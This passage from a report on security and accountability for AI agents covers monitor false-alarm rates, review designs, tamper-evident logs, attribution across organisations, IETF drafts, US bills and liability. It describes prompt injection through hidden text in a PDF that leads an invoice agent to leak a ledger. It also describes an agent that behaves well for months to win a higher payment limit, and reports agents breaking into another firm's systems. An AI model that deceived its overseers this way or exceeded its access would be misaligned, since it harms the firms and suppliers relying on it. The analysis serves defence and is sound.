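### Ten hijacked calls in a million

A monitor with good detection and false-alarm rates can still produce mostly false alarms if attacks are rare. Suppose a payment provider's agents make a million tool calls a day, 10 of them hijacked by attackers. A monitor that catches 90% of hijacked calls and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others would flag about 9 hijacked calls and 1,000 legitimate ones.

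It flags 9 of the 10 hijacked calls and 0.1% of the remaining 999,990, which is about 1,000. The provider therefore receives about 1,009 alarms a day, of which 9 are real. At five minutes each, checking them all would take 84 hours of work a day.

In general, if a share π of calls is hijacked, *d* is the detection rate and *f* is the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is

π*d* / (π*d* + (1 − π)*f*)

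This comes to 0.9% in the example. Catching all 10 hijacked calls would hardly help, because the monitor would still raise 1,000 false alarms. The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about nine in a million for half the alarms to be real.

Abbasi and colleagues note that Axelsson described this effect for intrusion detection in computer networks in 2000, yet evaluations of agent monitors have largely not accounted for it. In the eleven evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues audited, attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples, and none of the evaluations varied that share.

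They recalculated their own results for an attack rate of 2%, which is still 2,000 times the rate in the example. One detector scored a random hijacked trace higher than a random ordinary one 88% of the time, but at that attack rate it would raise 12.2 false alarms for every real one. On AgentDojo, AlignmentCheck would raise about nine false alarms for every real one with Llama and about two with Claude Sonnet 5.5.

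False alarms also accumulate over long tasks. If errors are independent, auto mode's rate of 0.4% per call gives an agent that makes 100 calls a 33% chance of at least one false alarm. The invoice agent makes four calls per invoice, so its chance is 1.6% per invoice.

### Second checks and risk thresholds

One way the provider can reduce the false alarms is to check flagged actions a second time. Anthropic's reviewer starts with a fast yes-or-no check that errs towards blocking. If this check flags an action, the same model examines the action again and reasons about it before deciding. The second check removed about 95% of the false alarms, but also about 11% of the correct ones.

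The table applies those proportions to the million calls. It also shows two kinds of threshold, with invented but plausible numbers. A stricter alarm threshold reduces the detection rate to 60% and the false-alarm rate to 0.01%. A risk threshold limits monitoring to the 50,000 calls that send money or data outside the firm, assuming these include all 10 hijacked calls.

| Design | Real alarms | False alarms | Hijacked calls missed |
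| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Monitor alone | 9 | 1,000 | 1 |
| Stricter alarm threshold | 6 | 100 | 4 |
| Second check on every alarm | 8 | 47 | 2 |
| Monitoring of risky calls only | 9 | 50 | 1 |
| Risky calls only, with a second check | 8 | 2 | 2 |

With the last design, one person could investigate every alarm in a morning. The numbers are optimistic, though. The false alarms that remain after a good first check are probably the hardest to rule out, so a second check may remove fewer of them. Two checks that use the same model and the same input also tend to make the same mistakes. And limiting the monitor to risky calls works only if someone has correctly identified which calls are risky. If changes to the ledger weren't included, the monitor would miss an attacker who altered it on Monday so that a legitimate-looking payment went to the wrong account on Friday.

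Auto mode applies a risk threshold, so the agent can read files and edit the current project without review. OpenAI uses more stages for the agents it runs internally. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (OpenAI, 2026) lists activation probes, which look for warning signs in a model's internal activity, followed by a reviewing model, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and a human response. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) reported several previously unknown weaknesses in the monitoring OpenAI had in place in July.

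A firm can also make each false alarm less disruptive. When auto mode blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. The system involves a person only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, so a false alarm usually leads to just one retry. This works for the invoice agent if it has another way to do its job, but not when the monitor has wrongly blocked the only correct payment.

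### The argument that nobody can verify intent

Some people conclude that no monitor can settle whether an agent is really working for its owner. Otsuka and colleagues consider this the most fundamental gap in agent identity, and ask whether anyone could ever prove an agent's intent cryptographically. A strong version of the argument goes like this:

1. Checks have access only to an agent's actions, tokens and configuration.
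2. The same action can serve the owner or an attacker.
3. Therefore, no check can separate an agent that is working for its owner from one that is working for an attacker.

The conclusion is too strong even if both premises are true. The argument rules out certainty, but it doesn't show that monitoring is uninformative. A check must treat an honest agent and a hijacked one alike if they produce exactly the same evidence, but the second premise is only that this can happen. Hijacked agents mail ledger extracts to strangers far more often than honest agents do, and a monitor can use that difference. In the example of the million calls, hijacking is very rare, but an alarm multiplies its odds by 0.9 / 0.001 = 900, whereas a valid registry entry barely changes them.

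The first premise is also false of some monitors, which read the agent's reasoning or internal activity. This helps most against an agent that openly reasons about following a stranger's instructions. But written reasoning is another output of the model and may omit things that influenced the action. It also reveals little when the agent has been deceived. An agent that has read a fake ledger response will honestly but mistakenly write that the invoice matches an order.

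Evidence from a model's internal states has similar limits. Otsuka and colleagues discuss SVIP, which derives an identity signal from these states. The signal can show that the expected model produced an output, but not that the model's reasoning was free of an attacker's influence.

The second premise depends on how much of the context counts as part of the action. Two payments of 1,600 euros to the same supplier may look identical unless the monitor's input shows that one account number came from the ledger and the other from a PDF. Anthropic removed tool results from the reviewer's input, accepting the loss of some of this information in return for better protection against injection. If a user never named a particular job, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent found the name in a query or made it up. A system that labels data by origin could perhaps recover much of the lost information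 by giving the reviewer the labels without the text.

Longer traces can distinguish other cases. One email to a supplier may be unremarkable by itself but may look suspicious if the agent has just read the orders of 199 other suppliers. Chu argues that authorised actions can cause harm in combination even when none is harmful alone, and that an attacker may plant text in an agent's memory weeks before it has any effect. The session in which the text is planted and the one in which it takes effect may each look normal. A monitor would have to connect the note about a new bank account with the email that prompted it, possibly across thousands of traces. None of the benchmarks in Chu's survey tests attacks that build up across sessions, so it is unclear how well any monitor does this.

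A more radical reply is that the firm doesn't need to know the agent's intent. Anthropic lists four reasons why an agent might do something dangerous: overeagerness, an honest mistake, an injected instruction, or a goal of its own. In all four cases, the response is to block the action. The reviewer checks whether the user authorised the action, and fixed rules apply without even that check. Judging what the owner wants is easier than judging the agent's motives, though the mistakes over consent show that it isn't always easy.

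This reply seems right for most of the invoice agent's work. If an attacker's text led the agent to make exactly the payment the firm wanted, with no other effects, the payment would do the firm no harm. When a payment is harmful, the harm comes from something other than the agent's motive, for example that the firm has already paid or the goods never arrived. A monitor with access to the firm's payment history and warehouse records can check for these problems without knowing why the agent acted.

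The hardest case is an agent that behaves well for months so that the firm will raise its payment limit. During that time, it would act as an honest agent would and make only payments the firm wanted. Unless its reasoning or internal activity revealed its plan, the monitor's first chance to catch it would be the first harmful payment, which could be as large as the new limit allowed.

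## Logs, attribution and legal responsibility for what an agent did

When a monitor misses a harmful action, the firm has to reconstruct what happened, usually from logs. The firm normally keeps those logs itself, so a bank or supplier in a dispute with the firm has reason to ask whether anyone has edited them.

### A hash chain for the invoice agent

A tamper-evident log is a record that someone can still alter, but not without leaving signs that others can detect. A simple design is the hash chain, in which each entry's hash also covers the hash of the entry before it. If *e*ᵢ is the text of entry *i* and *h*ᵢ is its hash, then

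*h*ᵢ = Hash(*h*ᵢ₋₁, *e*ᵢ)

where *h*₀ is an agreed starting value, such as a row of zeros. The table shows a chain for the morning when the invoice agent opened the PDF with the hidden white text. The hashes are invented and cut to four characters.

| Entry | Event | Previous hash | Hash |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10:02:10, read an email and its PDF | 0000 | 7b2e |
| 2 | 10:02:40, read the ledger | 7b2e | c915 |
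| 3 | 10:03:05, mailed a ledger extract to an outside address | c915 | 3fd0 |

Suppose an engineer tries to hide the leak by changing entry 3 to "mailed the supplier a confirmation". Anyone who recomputes the hash gets, say, a86b instead of 3fd0. If the engineer deletes entry 2, entry 3 still refers to c915, which no longer belongs to any entry.

A more careful engineer would change entry 3 and store the new hash as well. The log would then be consistent. To catch this, somebody outside the engineer's control needs a copy of the original last hash, so the firm's software should send 3fd0 to the auditor as soon as it computes that hash.

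| Alteration | Does the chain alone expose it? | Does the chain expose it if the auditor holds 3fd0? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Edit an entry but keep the old hashes | Yes | Yes |
| Delete or reorder earlier entries but keep the old hashes | Yes | Yes |
| Edit an entry and recompute all later hashes | No | Yes |
| Delete entry 3 | No | Yes |
| Record a false event in the first place | No | No |

A hash chain alone cannot show that entries are missing from its end, because the first two entries form a valid log without the third. The engineer can therefore delete entries added since the auditor last received a hash. If the agent handles 40 invoices in an eight-hour day and makes four tool calls for each, it makes about 20 calls an hour. If the firm sends the auditor the latest hash once an hour, the engineer could delete up to about 20 entries without being detected.

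### False entries and missing reasons

The hash chain protects whatever text the host puts into it. An intruder who controls the agent's host can email out the ledger, log that email as a confirmation to the supplier, and send the auditor a correct hash of the false entry.

In *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, a draft submitted to the IETF, Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026) argue that an agent's record of its own actions isn't strong enough evidence to convince a third party. They want each service to keep its own record of the requests it receives. The firm's mail server would then have an entry for the emailed ledger extract, including the address, and this entry would contradict the host's. An intruder would have to control both machines to hide the email.

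They also propose adding attestation to the records and registering them in a transparency log, like the one Agent Name Service uses for registry entries, so that an auditor could detect if a record was later replaced.

Even an accurate log may not show why the agent sent the email, because an agent that had confused two addresses could have left the same three entries.

An investigator could test whether the PDF caused the leak by rerunning the same configuration with simulated tools, 100 times on the original PDF and 100 times on a copy without the white text. If the agent mailed the ledger in 60 runs with the white text and in none without it, the white text very probably caused the leak. This test requires the PDF itself, not just its hash. It also requires the same model, which the model company may have withdrawn if the firm used it through an API.

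### Which agent acted, and who answers for it

Attribution means establishing which agent acted and on whose behalf, and records are often enough to do this. Legal responsibility for the action, such as having to pay compensation, also depends on law and contracts.

Legal responsibility can be clear when attribution is not, and vice versa. If a thousand copies of the invoice agent share one key, the firm may never find out which copy leaked the ledger, but it is still responsible to its suppliers. In another case, the logs may identify the copy, the PDF and the second the email was sent, but the firm and the company that sold it the agent may still disagree about who should pay.

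Attribution often fails for ordinary reasons. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post that draws on public comments, reports that people commonly give agents their own passwords. If the invoice agent logs in as the head of accounts, the bank's records will name the head of accounts for every payment. NIST warns that running agents on user accounts undermines non-repudiation, the ability to prove that someone took an action they later deny. The head of accounts could blame the agent for a payment they made themselves, and would struggle to prove that the agent had made one they knew nothing about.

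NIST adds that confirmation fatigue weakens the accountability that human approval was supposed to provide. A log entry for an approval at 10:04 shows that someone clicked a button using the head of accounts' login, but not that they read the request.

NIST recommends giving each agent its own identifier and credentials, tied to the identity of the user or system that operates it. It considers existing standards sufficient for doing this inside companies. This is harder with consumer agents, because a shop has little control over how its customers' agents identify themselves and may be unable to tell an agent from a person.

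### Records in several organisations

Attribution becomes harder when a task passes through several companies. In an example from Kühlewind and Birkholz, a user asks an agent for a cheap flight. The agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the user ends up with a business-class ticket that can't be cancelled. Without linked records, the user can't tell which of the three agents made the mistake, or whom to ask for a refund.

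The invoice agent has the same problem when it passes an invoice to an outside matching agent, which passes it to a payment provider's agent. For example, 1,600 euros might reach the wrong supplier.

| Organisation | What its log contains | What its log lacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The firm | The instruction to pay three invoices, and the hand-over to the matching agent | How the matching agent chose the supplier |
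| The software company | The invoice, the matched order and the approved payment | The original instruction and the bank's response |
| The payment provider | A request to pay 1,600 euros to a certain account | The reason for choosing that account |
| The bank | A valid token and a completed payment | Everything before the payment request |

The four logs could be hard to join even if each is a flawless hash chain, because each company has its own format and its own reference number for the job. An investigator could match entries by time and amount, but this becomes unreliable if the payment provider handles many payments of 1,600 euros.

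Kühlewind and Birkholz's remedy is an audit context that travels with each request. It contains a trace identifier shared by the whole task, a reference to the preceding event, and the identities of the agent and the person it acts for. Each organisation copies these details into its records, which come in four types:

- Interaction records contain instructions, approvals and refusals.
- Action records contain the calls that reached a tool or service.
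- Delegation records show who gave authority to whom, and with what limits.
- Authorisation transition records show each change in permissions, such as an approval, a narrower scope or a revocation.

An auditor could collect every record with the same trace identifier and work backwards from the payment to the instruction. If the software company's records show that the matching agent received the right invoice but returned the wrong supplier, the auditor can stop there.

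The proposal depends on every company in the delegation chain taking part. Sweeney (2026), an engineer, responded to an early version by asking how to join delegation chains when one step uses a browser cookie or an API key instead of OAuth. IETF's *Cross-Org Agent Delegation* (2026), another draft, points out that an organisation often has to judge authority issued by another organisation when the two have no agreement about the interaction. A company at fault also has an incentive to keep poor records. Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that their design doesn't deal with a service that refuses to record what happened, or with operators who all collude.

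Joined records can also make an unauthorised action look authorised. The invoice agent leaked the ledger while handling a genuine invoice, so the email would carry the same trace identifier as the payment. The auditor would find an unbroken chain from the head of accounts' instruction to the leak, with a valid token at every step. The auditor would still have to compare the instruction with the action to recognise the leak.

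### Traceability and privacy

Records that link an instruction to everything done to carry it out also reveal a lot about the person who gave it. Flanagan gives the example of someone who asks an agent to find a flight that suits their medical condition and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. A full record of that task would disclose the condition and the job search, whereas someone who visits several airline websites reveals to those sites only that they may want to travel.

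Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest putting only a hash of the conversation in the transparency log and keeping the text under tighter control. They would also allow a different identifier for each service, so that a bank and an airline couldn't link their records on the same customer. But the hash is useful only if somebody preserves the text, and an auditor needs a way to connect the separate identifiers. Registration also reveals that an interaction took place and when, even if its content stays secret.

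The firm's sensitive material is mostly commercial. A log containing every ledger entry the agent had read would hold the prices of all 200 suppliers, and a thief could take them from the log instead of the ledger. A sensible compromise would be for the firm to keep the documents in its own encrypted archive and send the auditor only hashes, provided the firm can't quietly delete documents that might embarrass it.

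### The IETF discussion in November 2026

Kühlewind (2026) argued in *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* that existing logs and authorisation systems can't reliably connect who started an action, under what authority, and how the permissions changed along the way. The proposal, made in May 2026, was for a session on whether the IETF should form a working group on these problems. The IETF declined the request on 6 July, but an AUDIT session went ahead at its San Francisco meeting in November.

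The session was a "birds of a feather" meeting, which the IETF uses to discuss a possible new area of work. The agenda excluded presentations of draft solutions. It began with the architecture, including the difference between logging and auditing, then covered examples from consumers, companies that set up cloud services, and recordings of audio and text. It set aside half an hour for open discussion of the proposed group's scope and charter.

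Kühlewind and Birkholz observe that an ordinary log of a payment may contain only "payment executed". An auditor also needs to know who asked for the payment, who approved it and how the agent got its authority.

These records have no common standard yet. Kühlewind and Birkholz's draft is an individual submission that expires in March 2027 unless they update it, and the field names in its examples are placeholders. For now, a firm that wants to be able to join its records with its partners' records has to negotiate this in their contracts.

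### Two bills in the US Congress

The AI AGENT Act would require providers of certain AI agents to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition agency. Senator Mark Warner introduced it as S. 5051 on 21 July 2026, and it went to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation (U.S. Senate, *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, 2026).

The bill's official purpose is to "promote competition and reduce consumer switching costs" in online services. Large platforms would have to let customers use agents from other companies. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reports that the June draft defined a large platform as one with at least 50 million US customers or subscribers in any of the previous 12 months.

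In return for access, the agents' providers would take on fiduciary-style duties on data use, privacy and cybersecurity that users can't waive, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), another law firm. The firm also describes a registration system in which providers certify that they comply. PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would Let Consumers Bring Their Own AI Agents* adds that agents would have to keep real-time records of their actions and could not hand authority to another agent without permission. The FTC would rely on independent certification groups to check compliance.

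The registration would therefore provide more evidence about conduct than today's registries, most of which record no duties. That evidence would still concern a provider's general practices, not any particular payment. The invoice agent would probably fall outside the bill, because it deals with a bank and suppliers on the firm's behalf, not with a large consumer platform.

The Stop Rogue AI Act is more relevant to the invoice agent's problems. Congressmen Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced it in the House on 9 September. *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (Office of Congressman Josh Gottheimer, 2026) cites as a reason for the bill a July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The Office of Senator Mark Warner (2026) released its draft of the AI AGENT Act on 29 June, before the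 incident, so the incident did not prompt that bill.

The Stop Rogue AI Act would direct NIST to write standards and guidance for organisations that use agents. Gottheimer's office lists four subjects:

- finding every agent on an organisation's systems and keeping a continuous inventory of them
- verifying who built and operates each agent, with evidence beyond the vendor's word
- monitoring agents in real time for prompt injection, data theft and actions outside their approved limits
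- allowing, denying or revoking an agent's access and actions at any time

Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the standards would also cover verifying agents' actions and generating "tamper-proof" logs. A hash chain makes a log only tamper-evident, since it can't stop anyone from deleting the file. "Verifying actions" could mean checking that a payment took place, that the token permitted it, or that the head of accounts wanted it. The first two are much easier to check, so firms would probably check only those if the standard didn't specify which it meant.

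Federal agencies and contractors would have to build the safeguards into how they buy and deploy agents. The sponsors describe standards, guidelines and best practices for other firms. Supporters include GoDaddy, which operates Agent Name Service, and Infoblox, which praises the bill for promoting ways to find agents through the domain name system. Both companies could profit from such standards, but their expertise also makes them obvious companies to consult.

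Neither bill has become law. Either one will lapse if Congress hasn't passed it when the current term ends on 3 January 2027, and its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it.

### The NIST agent identity project

NIST has already begun related work without waiting for Congress. Its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) published the concept paper by Booth and colleagues on 5 February and took comments until 2 April. The paper's questions for the project cover auditing and non-repudiation as well as least privilege.

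The NCCoE has since released a summary of the comments and now accepts feedback on a rolling basis, according to its *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. It is still using that feedback to decide the project's scope and whether to build a demonstration. The August post on credential sharing was the first in a series, which Booth (2026) continued on 27 October with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*.

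NIST's work could give firms practical guidance on combining existing identity standards. Courts and parties to a contract may treat this guidance as a measure of reasonable care, although it doesn't create liability by itself. A firm could find it hard to defend letting its agent use the head of accounts' password after NIST had warned against the practice.

### Who bears the loss

Flanagan suggests that the strongest reason to identify an agent may be to determine liability when something goes wrong. For example, an agent might exceed its budget, buy something its user had forbidden, or disclose confidential information while doing a legitimate task. Identifying the agent helps find the people involved, but they can still dispute who should pay.

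Disputes are easier to resolve when the agent acted outside its formal permissions. If the invoice agent requests 50,000 euros with a token that allows 5,000 and the bank pays anyway, the bank's records show that it ignored the limit. The firm would have a strong case for getting its money back.

Deciding who should bear the loss is harder when the token covers a payment that nobody wanted. Suppose text in a PDF tricks the agent into paying an approved supplier 4,900 euros for goods the firm never ordered. The bank can show that the signature and token were valid and that the payment was within the limit.

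The law on human agents is a partial analogy. A company is generally bound by what its agent does with actual authority. It can also be bound by apparent authority, where the company's own conduct gave the other side good reason to believe that the agent was authorised. The firm gave the bank such a reason by issuing the token. An AI agent isn't a legal person, so a court might instead treat it as a tool and the payment as the firm's own act. In either case, the firm would probably bear the loss at first.

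Under the EU's second payment services directive, PSD2, a payment is authorised only if the payer has consented to it, and a bank's record that someone used the right credential isn't necessarily enough to prove consent. These rules help the victim of a stolen token, but it is less clear that they help a firm that consented to its agent making the kind of payment in dispute. Business customers can also agree to waive some of these protections, including the rule on proof.

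The firm could then try to recover the money from someone else. The supplier would normally have to return a payment for goods it never delivered, but it may be insolvent or have disappeared. In that case, the firm's remaining options are the software company that provided the agent and perhaps the company that developed the model.

There is a good case for leaving the loss with the firm. It chose to use an agent, benefits from the saved labour and sets the agent's limits. It could have required a second approval for any new order. If someone else covered its losses, it would have less reason to take such precautions.

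But the firm can't retrain the model or inspect how it tells instructions from data. The companies that built the agent can improve its resistance for every customer at once, but they have less incentive to if customers always bear the losses. It seems reasonable to hold the firm responsible for limits it set carelessly, and the provider for safeguards that didn't work as promised. A court would then need to know what the agent read, which configuration was running and whether the provider's safeguards were on, so the case could depend on the quality of the logs.

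The sponsors' summaries of the two bills don't set out how to divide such a loss among the firm, its bank, its supplier and the agent's provider. The summary of the *AI AGENT Act* from Senator Mark Warner's office describes a duty of loyalty to the user, but an agent fooled by a fake order isn't disloyal in any ordinary sense. The provider's cybersecurity duty looks more relevant, but its effect would depend on how much resistance to attack it requires, since even the best models sometimes follow injected instructions. The summary of the Stop Rogue AI Act doesn't indicate whether a firm that followed NIST's standards would have a defence if its agent caused harm anyway.

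When a ledger leaks, much of the harm falls on suppliers whose prices have become public. They never chose the agent and probably have no contract with the company that built it. They could sue the firm, perhaps for breach of confidence, but would have to show what the disclosure cost them. A supplier that loses a contract six months later may be unable to prove that its competitor had seen the ledger.
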